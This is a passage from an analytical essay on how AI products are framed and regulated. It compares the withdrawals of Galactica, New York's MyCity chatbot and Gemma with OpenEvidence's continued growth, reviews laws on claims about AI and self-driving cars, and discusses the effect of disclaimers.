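The demo's withdrawal is the most-cited fact about Galactica, but it isn't certain that the criticism caused it. Pineau says Meta acted so that people wouldn't be misled, and LeCun's tweet reads as if the critics had won. Taylor, however, told Lambert that he wasn't sure he could discuss why the demo came down, and that people would be astonished if they knew the true reasons. He may have meant only an internal quarrel about how to respond to the bad press.

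### What two cases can show

Galactica was described more grandly than ChatGPT, but it also had less suitable training, a more expert audience, a less trusted maker, narrower uses and a weaker reason to stay online. All six differences made Galactica more likely to be withdrawn, and it is impossible to tell from only two cases how much each contributed.

The contrast between Galactica and ChatGPT is therefore only weak evidence that framing matters a lot. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Meta would withdraw Galactica and OpenAI would keep ChatGPT if framing matters a lot, and a 40% chance if it hardly matters. Someone who began undecided, at 50%, should then be 60% confident that framing matters a lot. These figures are guesses, but the true value of the 40% figure can't be very low, because so many other differences also made that outcome more likely.

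The example also looks weaker beside other launches. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 for posting racist messages, although nobody had presented it as an authority. OpenAI kept GPT-5 online in 2025 despite the mockery that followed its claim of PhD-level expertise. People who want to illustrate the danger of claiming authority naturally choose Galactica and ChatGPT because that pair fits the argument.

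Hallucination alone was not enough to get a language model withdrawn in 2022, since ChatGPT also hallucinated and stayed available. Galactica was withdrawn even though it had four disclaimers and scored higher than GPT-3 on scientific equations.

Taylor told Lambert that if the universe ran several times, Galactica would have succeeded in some runs. Meta left the models available, so a researcher could test a small part of that claim by putting the same model behind two web pages, one presenting it as a guide to scientific knowledge and the other as a research preview of a chat program. The researcher would learn little about 2022, though, because people now know what a language model is and expect far more of one.

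## New York's chatbot, Google's Gemma and OpenEvidence

Three later cases fit poorly with the pattern Galactica suggests, in which a company claims too much authority for a system, the system makes mistakes, and public anger forces it offline. New York City kept an official chatbot running for almost two years after journalists found it advising businesses to break the law. Google removed its model Gemma from one of its websites after a senator complained, although the company had presented Gemma only as a tool for developers. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, has kept expanding since pharmacy researchers reported a dangerous error in its advice.

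### Counting the systems that stayed

Withdrawn systems are easy to find because a withdrawal makes news. But someone who studies only those systems can't tell whether claiming authority makes withdrawal more likely.

If eight of ten withdrawn systems had claimed expertise, the significance of that share would depend on how many systems of each kind made similar mistakes and stayed online. If 100 systems made such mistakes and 80 of them had claimed expertise, owners withdrew 10% of the systems that claimed expertise (8 of 80) and 10% of the rest (2 of 20). If only 40 had claimed expertise, the rates are 20% (8 of 40) and about 3% (2 of 60), which would suggest that systems claiming expertise are much more likely to be withdrawn.

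Systems that kept running after criticism are hard to count. Nearly every language model makes mistakes, most of those mistakes go unreported, and the press rarely returns to a system that stays online. The count also depends on its date, since New York's chatbot was still running throughout 2025 but had been withdrawn by February 2026. A fairer study might take every medical or government chatbot released in one year, record what its maker claimed and what errors people found, and check two years later which ones were still running.

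Three cases are too few to estimate such rates, especially when they are well known because something went wrong. But a single authoritative system that stays in use after serious errors is enough to show that authority and error don't always lead to withdrawal. The details of the cases also suggest what else influences the people who decide whether to withdraw a system.

### Advice on an official website

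Eric Adams, then New York's mayor, introduced the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help business owners navigate the city's rules. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, says the city offered it as a "one-stop shop". He dates the launch to October, while the city's auditors date it to September.

In late March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that some of the chatbot's advice was illegal. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* describes the tests it had run with another newsroom, THE CITY. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers (federal help with rent), and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also couldn't state the minimum wage.

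The following week, the chatbot was still giving false answers to the Associated Press. According to Offenhartz, it said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. When someone asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, it said yes and added that the restaurant should assess the damage and inform the customers.

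The cheese answer resembles the silly failures that greatly reduced trust in the parenting chatbot Dewey. The answer about tips is more dangerous because a new employer might well believe it. Workers who never asked the chatbot anything would then lose money, and the voucher advice could harm tenants in the same way. Journalists obtained these answers by testing the chatbot, so it is unclear whether any business acted on them.

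The official website gave people a reason to believe the advice. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press, "There's a different level of trust that's given to government." The city did not close the chatbot that spring, which suggests that authority and error together are not enough to make a city close a system.

Adams instead admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" and kept it, arguing that people develop technology by finding its faults in public. The page already carried a warning about incorrect and harmful answers, and the city soon strengthened its advice not to treat the answers as legal guidance. The Markup reports that the city also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept. But in March 2025, a year after the scandal, the city expanded the chatbot to cover material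 from 311, its general information service.

The New York City Comptroller's December 2025 audit report on the city's Office of Technology and Innovation found that the chatbot's answers were still inconsistent. When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

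The auditors and the city's technology office disagreed about how well the chatbot performed. The office said it was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of its responses drew negative feedback. The auditors calculated that it was 84.8% to 92.7% accurate in August 2025, and said 71% of the feedback was negative.

Both feedback figures can come from the same clicks. In July and August 2025 people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 rated an answer, and 50 of those disapproved, which is 71% of the ratings and about 2.3% of the questions. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many users were unhappy, because the lower one is accurate only if everyone who didn't click was satisfied, and the higher one covers only people who felt strongly enough to click.

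By the same numbers, the chatbot received about 35 questions a day in a city of more than eight million people, so few people would probably have missed it.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026. At a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The Markup couldn't establish the running cost, but building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving would not close the gap, and presented the chatbot as an example of careless spending. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended".

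Mamdani's stated reasons for ending the chatbot were cost and uselessness, but its illegal advice also contributed. A spokesperson told The Markup that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen its reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. The decision came only after some 22 months and a change of mayor. Adams had promised "the best chatbot system on the globe", so closing it would have meant admitting failure. Mamdani could close it and blame his predecessor. He may also have benefited because people who see one public AI system fail tend to expect the same of others.

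### A developer's tool and a senator

Google promotes Gemma as a family of open, lightweight models that developers can build into their own products. In 2025 people could also try it in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. Google presents Gemma much more modestly than a city presents an official guide to its own laws.

*ICYMI in TechCrunch* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) reproduces a TechCrunch report on the incident. When asked whether Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign. Nobody had made such an accusation, the trooper did not exist, and the campaign was in 1998. The answer included links that seemed to support it, but they led to error pages and unrelated news articles.

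Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that this was "not a harmless 'hallucination'" but defamation. On the evening of Friday 31 October, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. It said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". Developers could still use the models through an API, which lets their own programs send requests. Google didn't mention Blackburn's letter, so the main evidence that it caused the removal is the timing.

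Google's modest description of Gemma did not prevent the complaint. A description affects how people judge a system by changing what they expect, but the system's answers can reach people who have never seen the description. Someone who received a copy of Gemma's reply would read a criminal allegation with links to apparent news reports, and might not know that Google meant the model for programmers.

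How a system is described matters even less to the person its answer is about. Someone whom a program falsely accuses of a crime has a grievance whether its maker described it as a reliable reference work or an experimental toy. The experiments on contrast and assimilation measured the reactions of people using a system, so they provide little evidence about people in Blackburn's position.

Google's framing of Gemma affected what it withdrew. Because Google had stated a purpose for the model, it could blame the problem on the wrong people using it, and address the problem by closing the website where they had found it. The model available to developers could presumably still invent the same story. If Google had marketed Gemma to the public as a source of facts, closing one website would have been a much less convincing response.

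Who complained probably mattered too. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had already sued Google, alleging that its models, including Gemma, had falsely described him as a sexual abuser. Blackburn raised the lawsuit at a Senate hearing, where a Google vice-president replied that hallucinations were a known issue and the company was working to reduce them. Google kept Gemma in AI Studio until after her letter. A senator can question Google's executives in public, which most people who find a false story about themselves can't do. But the complaints may also have had a cumulative effect, and Blackburn accused Google of bias against conservatives as well as inaccuracy.

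### A clinical tool that kept growing

OpenEvidence is a free, ad-funded search engine that answers doctors' questions using medical literature. Few AI products claim more authority. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the company's claim that it helps doctors "make high-stakes decisions at the point of care". In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) called itself "America's most widely used medical knowledge platform".

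The University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (8 September 2026) describes errors that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found in the tool's advice. The tool made mistakes in dosing a heart medication, including recommending a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that didn't apply.

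According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice for health librarians in Wisconsin, the researchers asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and reviewed earlier studies of it. The notice appeared in June, so the paper had been out for months before the university publicised it. Testing selected questions is a good way to find out what kinds of mistakes a tool makes, but not how often. Bergsbaken recommended using such tools "in tandem with other resources" rather than abandoning them.

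Other tests were more favourable. Pharmacy Times (2026) describes a comparison of AI tools on questions about medicines, in which OpenEvidence gave one inaccurate answer and scored 95%, while ChatGPT scored 40%. One error at 95% implies only about 20 questions, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 of the tool's citations and did not confirm any as fabricated.

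Lotan and colleagues didn't check whether the cited research supported the answers, however, and in the miscarriage answer it didn't. That mistake is harder to notice than an invented citation. Anyone who looks up an invented paper will find that it doesn't exist, but a doctor has to read a real paper and know enough to see that it concerns a different kind of patient.

Omissions are even harder to notice. They made up 76.6% of the harmful errors in NOHARM, a test based on about 1,100 real clinical cases (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*). Palmer reports that the four clinical tools tested, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. On this evidence, OpenEvidence's medical framing reflects a real advantage as well as marketing.

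Researchers at NYU Langone Health had reached the opposite conclusion in *Nature Medicine* in June. In their study, general models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI beat OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool on three sets of questions. OpenEvidence objected that two of the sets were public, so the general models might have learned the answers in training. That is reasonable, but OpenEvidence also did worse on 100 unpublished questions from NYU doctors. The company questioned how the researchers had chosen those questions.

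The company does not appear to have replied publicly to the Wisconsin paper, but it objected strongly to the NYU one. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that it asked the journal to retract the study, demanded a public apology, and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The researchers stood by their work. The difference in response makes commercial sense, because a study that ranks a product below its competitors gives customers a reason to switch, while a paper that describes particular errors and advises doctors to check other sources is much less threatening.

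Use of OpenEvidence had grown quickly before the university's announcement. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises a paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, three of whose authors work for OpenEvidence. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the number of clinicians using the tool each month rose from 355 to 703,265. In total, they asked roughly 271 million questions. An error rate of just one dangerous answer in 10,000 would mean about 27,000 dangerous answers.

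Those figures end in June, so they can't show whether doctors used the tool less after September. On the day of the university's announcement, Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026) gave the company better publicity. Landi's *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI* (2026) reports that later that month OpenEvidence announced a partnership to reach doctors in Africa and Asia. Since December, hospitals across the United States have also been able to connect the tool to their patient records for free, according to Healthcare Dive's *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (2026). Wider availability doesn't prove that more doctors use the tool, but this expansion would be surprising if trust had collapsed.

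Some doctors find OpenEvidence useful even though they know about its errors. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from it than from the leading general models, but that following all its recommendations "would be crazy". Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, uses it for simple questions such as drug doses, the kind of question that produced the Wisconsin researchers' most alarming example.

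Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, argues that doctors' training lets them judge the tool's accuracy. He says they begin with questions they can already answer, then branch out. This is a sensible way to test a source, but a cardiologist who gets good answers about heart drugs has learned little about the tool's advice on miscarriages. According to Nonalgorithmic, between 35% and 88% of clinicians' questions fell outside their own field, depending on specialty. Some of doctors' apparent tolerance of OpenEvidence's errors may therefore come from not noticing them.

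In July the company introduced letter grades for its answers, based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. The grades should help doctors tell strong studies from weak ones, but may not help much when a strong study is irrelevant to the patient.

### Who could switch the system off

| | MyCity chatbot | Gemma in AI Studio | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
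| Framing | Official guide to city rules | Tool for developers | Support for doctors' decisions |
| Serious error | Advice to break employment and housing law | Invented criminal allegation | Dangerously high dose of a heart drug |
| People at risk | Workers, tenants and business owners | Senator Blackburn | Patients |
| Who could withdraw it | The mayor | Google | The company |
| Cost of withdrawal | Very low | Low, since developers kept access | Most of the company's business |
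| Outcome | Closed after about 22 months | Removed from one website soon after the complaint | Still expanding |

How each system was presented is a poor predictor of what happened to it. OpenEvidence was presented as the most authoritative of the three, and for the most dangerous decisions, yet it is still available. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio even though it was presented as the least authoritative. The seriousness of the errors doesn't predict the outcomes either, since an overdose of a heart drug can kill.

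How much each operator stood to lose by withdrawing its system explains the outcomes better. Google gave up little by removing Gemma from a single website, and Mamdani saved money by closing a chatbot that few people used. Investors valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion in January 2026, and its business depends on doctors using the tool. Hospitals and individual doctors can stop using it, but they can't withdraw it for everyone else. Palmer notes that the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, doesn't regulate OpenEvidence.

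However, an explanation that fits three cases is easy to find once the results are known. This one also does not easily account for the 22 months that New York kept its chatbot, unless it includes Adams's embarrassment at closing his own project.

Presenting a system as an authority may also protect it from withdrawal if it is useful enough for people to build it into their work. OpenEvidence attracted hundreds of thousands of clinicians partly by presenting itself as a serious medical tool, and those users now make it very hard to withdraw. Official status didn't protect MyCity in this way, perhaps because a business owner might need it once a year, whereas a doctor has new questions every day.

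Keeping a flawed system can also be the right decision. Lazarus reports that NOHARM found doctors gave better care with AI than without it. If that holds for OpenEvidence in ordinary practice, withdrawing the tool could harm more patients than its errors do. That argument doesn't apply to New York's chatbot, which told employers to take their workers' tips, because the city already published its rules elsewhere.

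The three cases also differ in how easily a victim could trace the harm to the AI system. Blackburn knew immediately that Gemma's story was false, and the text came directly from Google's model. A waiter whose employer kept part of the tips would blame the employer. A patient given too much of a heart drug would blame the doctor, and might never learn that the doctor had consulted OpenEvidence.

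## Laws on presenting a machine as an expert

New York closed its chatbot and Google removed Gemma long after choosing how to describe them. The law can intervene earlier, when a maker decides how to describe a product. Some statutes reserve certain words for approved products or licensed people, and consumer law requires evidence for claims about performance. Under US medical-device law and the European Union's AI Act, which safety duties apply depends partly on how the maker describes the product. Unlike the Benavides lawsuit, these rules can apply even if nobody has been hurt.

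### Reserved words

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary bar businesses from using certain terms to promote a vehicle unless the government has authorised it as self-driving. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone having to watch the road and be ready to step in.

In its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2025), the Department for Transport asked the public which terms to reserve. The paper cites a 2022 survey of 2,000 British car owners, in which 52% of respondents, and 77% of those aged 17 to 25, wrongly believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. The survey is good evidence of confusion but doesn't show that advertising caused it. The experiments with names such as "AutonoDrive" are more useful on that point.

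In July 2026 the UK government settled on eight terms to restrict in vehicle advertising. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists all eight, including "self-driving", "driverless", "drive itself" and "autonomous driving". "Automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only as descriptions of a whole vehicle, so a carmaker can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking". The rules are due to take effect on 7 January 2027. Until then, only general consumer law stops a British dealer from calling an ordinary car "driverless". Afterwards, the maximum penalty will be an unlimited fine and two years in prison, and company directors can be personally liable.

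Under the new offence, prosecutors won't have to prove that an advertisement was false or misled anyone. The Department for Transport gives the example of an unauthorised car whose television advertisement says "we have applied for authorisation to allow it to drive itself". The advertisement would be an offence even if the statement were true, because viewers may remember only that the car has something to do with self-driving. A firm offering "self-drive van hire" has a defence, since nobody would think the van drives itself.

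"Autopilot" isn't on the list. The department thought a company might use such a brand name without misleading people, depending on the rest of its marketing, so it left brand names to a second offence. That offence, due to start on the same day, covers any commercial message likely to make drivers think that an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), the government will treat "robotaxi" and "AI driver" in the same way. A fixed list is easy to enforce, but companies can easily get around it with a new word. The broader offence covers new words too, but a court has to decide what is likely to confuse people.

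In California, it was already a crime for an unlicensed person to use certain medical titles and letters that imply a licence to practise. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (AB 489, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, makes those bans enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. The state boards that license doctors, nurses and other health workers can ask a court to stop a violation.

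The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that some platforms were running chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors or psychologists. AB 489 covers an AI system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so a company is responsible if its chatbot tells a user halfway through a conversation that it is a registered nurse. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that repeats the claim to 10,000 people could in principle produce 10,000 violations.

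The bill passed the Assembly 79 to 0, and the committee knew of no opposition. Its sponsors were the California Medical Association and the Service Employees International Union. Doctors know the dangers of bad medical advice, but they also have a commercial interest in limiting who can sound like a doctor.

AB 489 restricts claims of holding a licence more than claims of skill. It would probably not stop a company from advertising that its program diagnoses skin cancer more accurately than most doctors. It also would not cover OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert, because a doctorate is not a licence to treat patients.

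### The case against "Autopilot"

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, and can suspend those licences for misleading advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022) reports that the agency filed two complaints against Tesla in July 2022. The complaints concerned the product names and statements on Tesla's website, such as a promise that owners would only have to name a destination.

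An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025, found both names misleading, and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The California DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

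Tesla complied, and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

But Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports the company's main argument, that the agency never proved consumers were actually confused. Electrek, which is openly scornful of the lawsuit, adds that a poll Tesla presented at the hearing found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. That is a lot of drivers if they are confused about who has to watch the road. The poll also means that most buyers understood the product, so the outcome may depend on whether the law requires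 proof that people were misled or only that the wording was likely to mislead them.

The Benavides jury awarded far more money than the DMV ever threatened to take, but the DMV got the name changed without having to prove what any particular driver had read or believed.

### Proof for a "robot lawyer"

A company can avoid every reserved word and still claim that its product works as well as a professional. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such a claim if the company has no good evidence for it.

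DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point for $36 every two months. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay said customers could "sue anyone" at the press of a button and get "ironclad" letters demanding payment. Its website also credited the Los Angeles Times with a quotation that described the robot's work as astonishingly similar to a human lawyer's. A high-school student had written it in an opinion piece on a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own writing.

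The service did much less than a lawyer would. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe it in one short phrase. The chatbot then asked for any questions or concerns, but answered whatever the customer wrote with the same irrelevant reply about account settings. Finally, it produced a half-page letter containing the phrase and a demand for money.

The FTC's main charge was that DoNotPay had no evidence for its claim. The company had never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer. Its staff had not checked the accuracy of most of the legal documents, and it had not hired lawyers to check them. None of the service's software, which included OpenAI's ChatGPT, had been trained on a complete and current collection of US law.

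Under this approach, a claim can be unlawful even if it later turns out to be true, because an advertiser needs the evidence when it makes the claim. Even if DoNotPay's letters had been as good as a lawyer's, the company would have lacked the evidence when it said so.

DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" claim could have been hard to test because it doesn't promise anything precise, so the FTC asked what customers would take it to mean. It concluded that the company was claiming to apply the relevant law to each customer's facts, use legal knowledge to avoid problems such as missed deadlines, and detect legal violations on customers' websites. Each of these claims can be checked. The FTC's method partly avoids an awkward result of Moran's account of assurance, which is that a vague boast creates a weak duty.

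DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, DoNotPay may not claim that any of its online services performs like a professional unless it has reliable evidence of a kind that experts in the field accept. The restriction covers accounting, medicine, teaching and scientific research as well as law.

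The payment was small, about what 900 members would have paid in a year at $36 every two months. The lasting restriction probably matters more, especially since DoNotPay had broken an earlier promise. In January 2022 its chief executive told the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the company kept using it.

The order binds only DoNotPay, but the ban on deceptive advertising that it enforces applies to other companies too. By the same standard, GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 might support a claim that it can do well-defined calculations in theoretical physics, but not a claim that it is an expert physicist, since the test didn't cover most of a physicist's job.

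A company can also meet the standard by claiming less. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which commented on the order, wanted the FTC to require audits of DoNotPay's system. The FTC (2025) declined because the company would need evidence before making claims anyway. But if DoNotPay makes no claims about how well its letters work, the order doesn't require it to test them.

### When the description decides the duties

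US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, which includes diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determines the intended use from evidence such as labels, advertisements, the maker's statements and the product's design. A maker's claims can therefore turn ordinary software into a medical device, just as a thermometer sold for fish tanks becomes one if it is sold for checking a child's fever.

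The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a similar test. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in the instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Some purposes make a system "high-risk", and its provider must then manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and allow for human oversight. If another company gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, that company takes on the provider's duties.

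Suppose a firm is considering three ways to sell a language model that can answer questions about medicines. The model and its error rate are the same in all three.

A firm could first describe its AI system as "a chat assistant for everyday questions". People will ask it about their prescriptions, but the publicity gives it no medical purpose, so the FDA would probably not treat it as a medical device. In the EU, the assistant would probably not count as high-risk. The firm would still have to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and it would have separate duties if it had built the underlying model.

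The firm could instead sell it as "a prescription checker for doctors, with sources for every recommendation". This is plainly a medical purpose, but in the United States Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals from medical device rules, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The checker might qualify. OpenEvidence, which the FDA doesn't regulate, is also aimed at doctors and cites its sources. In the EU, the firm would have heavier duties if it used the same description. Software that informs decisions about treatment generally counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess, and the AI Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk.

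The third option is to tell patients, "Find out which of your medicines are safe to take together." The US exemption for advice to professionals no longer applies because patients are using the software, so the firm might need the FDA's permission before selling it. In the EU, the software would again be classed as a medical device and as high-risk. If the firm also named the program "Dr Rowan" and gave it a portrait in a white coat, the firm could break California's AB 489, and the FTC could ask for proof that the program performs like a doctor.

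The EU's medical-device rules already apply, but the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices have not yet started. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

The same risk of a wrong dose can be lawful in a chat assistant but unlawful in a medicine checker. A patient who has been invited to rely on the checker is more likely to act on a wrong answer than someone who tries the same question on the assistant, so it makes sense to require more testing of the checker.

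### Disclaimers that contradict the product

Where a maker's legal duties depend on what it says a product is for, the maker has a reason to deny the product's obvious purpose. A chatbot could ask about a user's symptoms, name a likely disease and recommend a treatment, all above a notice saying that it does not give medical advice. The notice looks like an easy way to avoid those duties, and the public would get the same product with an added disclaimer.

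Regulators have mostly rejected disclaimers as a defense for misleading claims. Tesla said on its website that its features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. In its 2022 complaints, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the California DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the product's label, was itself misleading and "does not cure the violation".

Britain's list of reserved terms is stricter than California's approach. The Department for Transport says that a company that calls an unauthorised car "self-driving" commits the offence even if it adds that the system works "under human supervision". California's DMV accepted a similar qualification from Tesla, "(Supervised)", although a judge had called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek. Even with that qualifier, the name would probably be illegal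 in Britain from January 2027 for a car without authorisation.

A company accused of Britain's broader offence has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to prevent drivers from being confused, according to Morgan Lewis. Clear warnings could presumably count as one of those precautions, though a court might give little weight to a warning that the rest of the advertisement contradicts.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to make DoNotPay warn customers that its legal advice might be inaccurate. The FTC declined, preferring to rely on its ban on misleading and unsupported claims. This avoids the worst result, in which DoNotPay keeps the name "robot lawyer" and adds a disclaimer telling customers not to rely on it.

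Intended-use rules have a similar safeguard, because regulators can look beyond the terms of service. If a firm's advertisements show patients using its chatbot to choose medicines, a "for information only" notice is weak evidence that the firm intended something else. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for misuse they could reasonably foresee, so a provider can't ignore a common use just because it forbids that use in its instructions.

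These laws work best against a maker that claims too much and then disclaims it, and do much less about one that claims very little. Millions of people ask general chatbots about their health, and the companies behind them can know this without advertising a medical product. A chat assistant and a medicine checker that run on the same model can give a patient the same dangerous answer, but only the checker's maker may have had to test it for that use.

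## What an honest description of an AI system requires

A company can obey all of these laws and still leave the public with a badly mistaken idea of its product, for example by giving it a vague but impressive name or by calling a very capable system a chat assistant. An honest description must also lead people to expect roughly the abilities and errors the system has, so that they rely on it where it is reliable and check it elsewhere.

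Companies have a commercial reason to overstate what their AI systems can do. In the travel-bot research, people were much keener to try a bot that sounded competent, although those who used an undersold one liked it better afterwards. Suppose 10,000 people see an advertisement. If a strong claim persuades 3,000 of them to try the product and 40% stay, the company gains 1,200 customers. If a modest claim persuades 1,500 and 60% stay, it gains 900. The modest company's users are happier, but it would have to keep 80% of the people who tried its product to match the other's customer numbers. The strong claim also leaves 1,800 people who tried the product and quit, compared with 600, and some of them will complain to their friends. But that damage comes later, and part of it falls on other AI companies.

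A company could instead deliberately undersell its system to get the better ratings. Its customers would be no better informed, and those who believed the description would avoid a useful tool. In the NOHARM test of clinical advice, doctors gave better care with AI than without it, so a doctor who had read that such systems were toys might have treated patients worse.

Describing an AI system as less capable than it is also stops people from guarding against it. De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean, the program he created for checking mathematical proofs. After two investigations into such flaws in August 2026, Lean's developers strengthened its core and added four more checkers, so that a mistake in one is less likely to let a false proof through. A team that thought of AI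 agents as friendly helpers prone to silly slips would have had little reason to take these precautions.

### Warning that AI can make mistakes

The usual compromise is to make the product sound impressive and add a line saying that AI can make mistakes. Metzger, Miller and colleagues tested both parts in *Empowering calibrated (dis-)Trust in conversational agents* (2024). Telling people beforehand that a conversational agent might give faulty information did not change how much they trusted it, but an authoritative style raised their trust. If the same is true of real products, a warning under confident prose won't offset the trust that the prose adds. Galactica's four disclaimers didn't protect it from criticism either, though its critics had read them.

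A newer experiment points the same way but offers much weaker evidence. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people about ten short passages each, on medicine, finance or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. However, people rated that influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at only 3.40 for the bold version, so the question probably didn't measure the disclaimers' influence well.

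Some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty, and one said they had more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. A disclaimer could therefore act as an authority cue. Phrases such as "experts recommend" didn't raise trust in the experiment (3.90 with them and 3.97 without).

Medical disclaimers became rarer in AI models' answers between 2022 and 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released in those years, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025.

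The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, so the comparison is partly between different makers. But disclaimers also declined among OpenAI's own models, from 16.5% of GPT-4's answers to none of GPT-4.5's. The result for medical images is less clear, because Sharma and colleagues' 2025 average of 1.05% is hard to reconcile with their figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranged from 26% for skin photographs to 69% for chest X-rays.

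The study also didn't count advice to see a doctor, and it tested the models directly rather than through the apps most patients use, which may show a fixed notice below every answer. The tests ran between February and April 2025, and companies have since replaced most of those models.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer. The experiments suggest that patients would lose little without a generic disclaimer, but a specific one might be worth keeping. The old disclaimers were not usefully specific. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. A patient who noticed this pattern would have concluded that the model was most reliable on drug interactions. Sharma and colleagues also recommend that disclaimers adapt to the seriousness of the question, which would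 be an improvement.

Among the image models, the more accurate ones tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). That is partly reasonable, since a better system needs fewer warnings. It is a problem only if the warnings decrease faster than the errors, and checking this requires knowing the error rate.

Designers can also build restraint into the system instead of printing a disclaimer underneath. *Trust by Design* (2026) describes CASELy, a conversational agent that asks students reflective questions based on what they have written and refuses to give advice or interpretations. In a small randomised trial, students rated the experience much higher with the dialogue than without it. But the main figures measure how pleasant the agent was to use, so they don't establish that students relied on it appropriately. A program that only asks questions also can't help someone who needs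 to know whether two medicines are safe together.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

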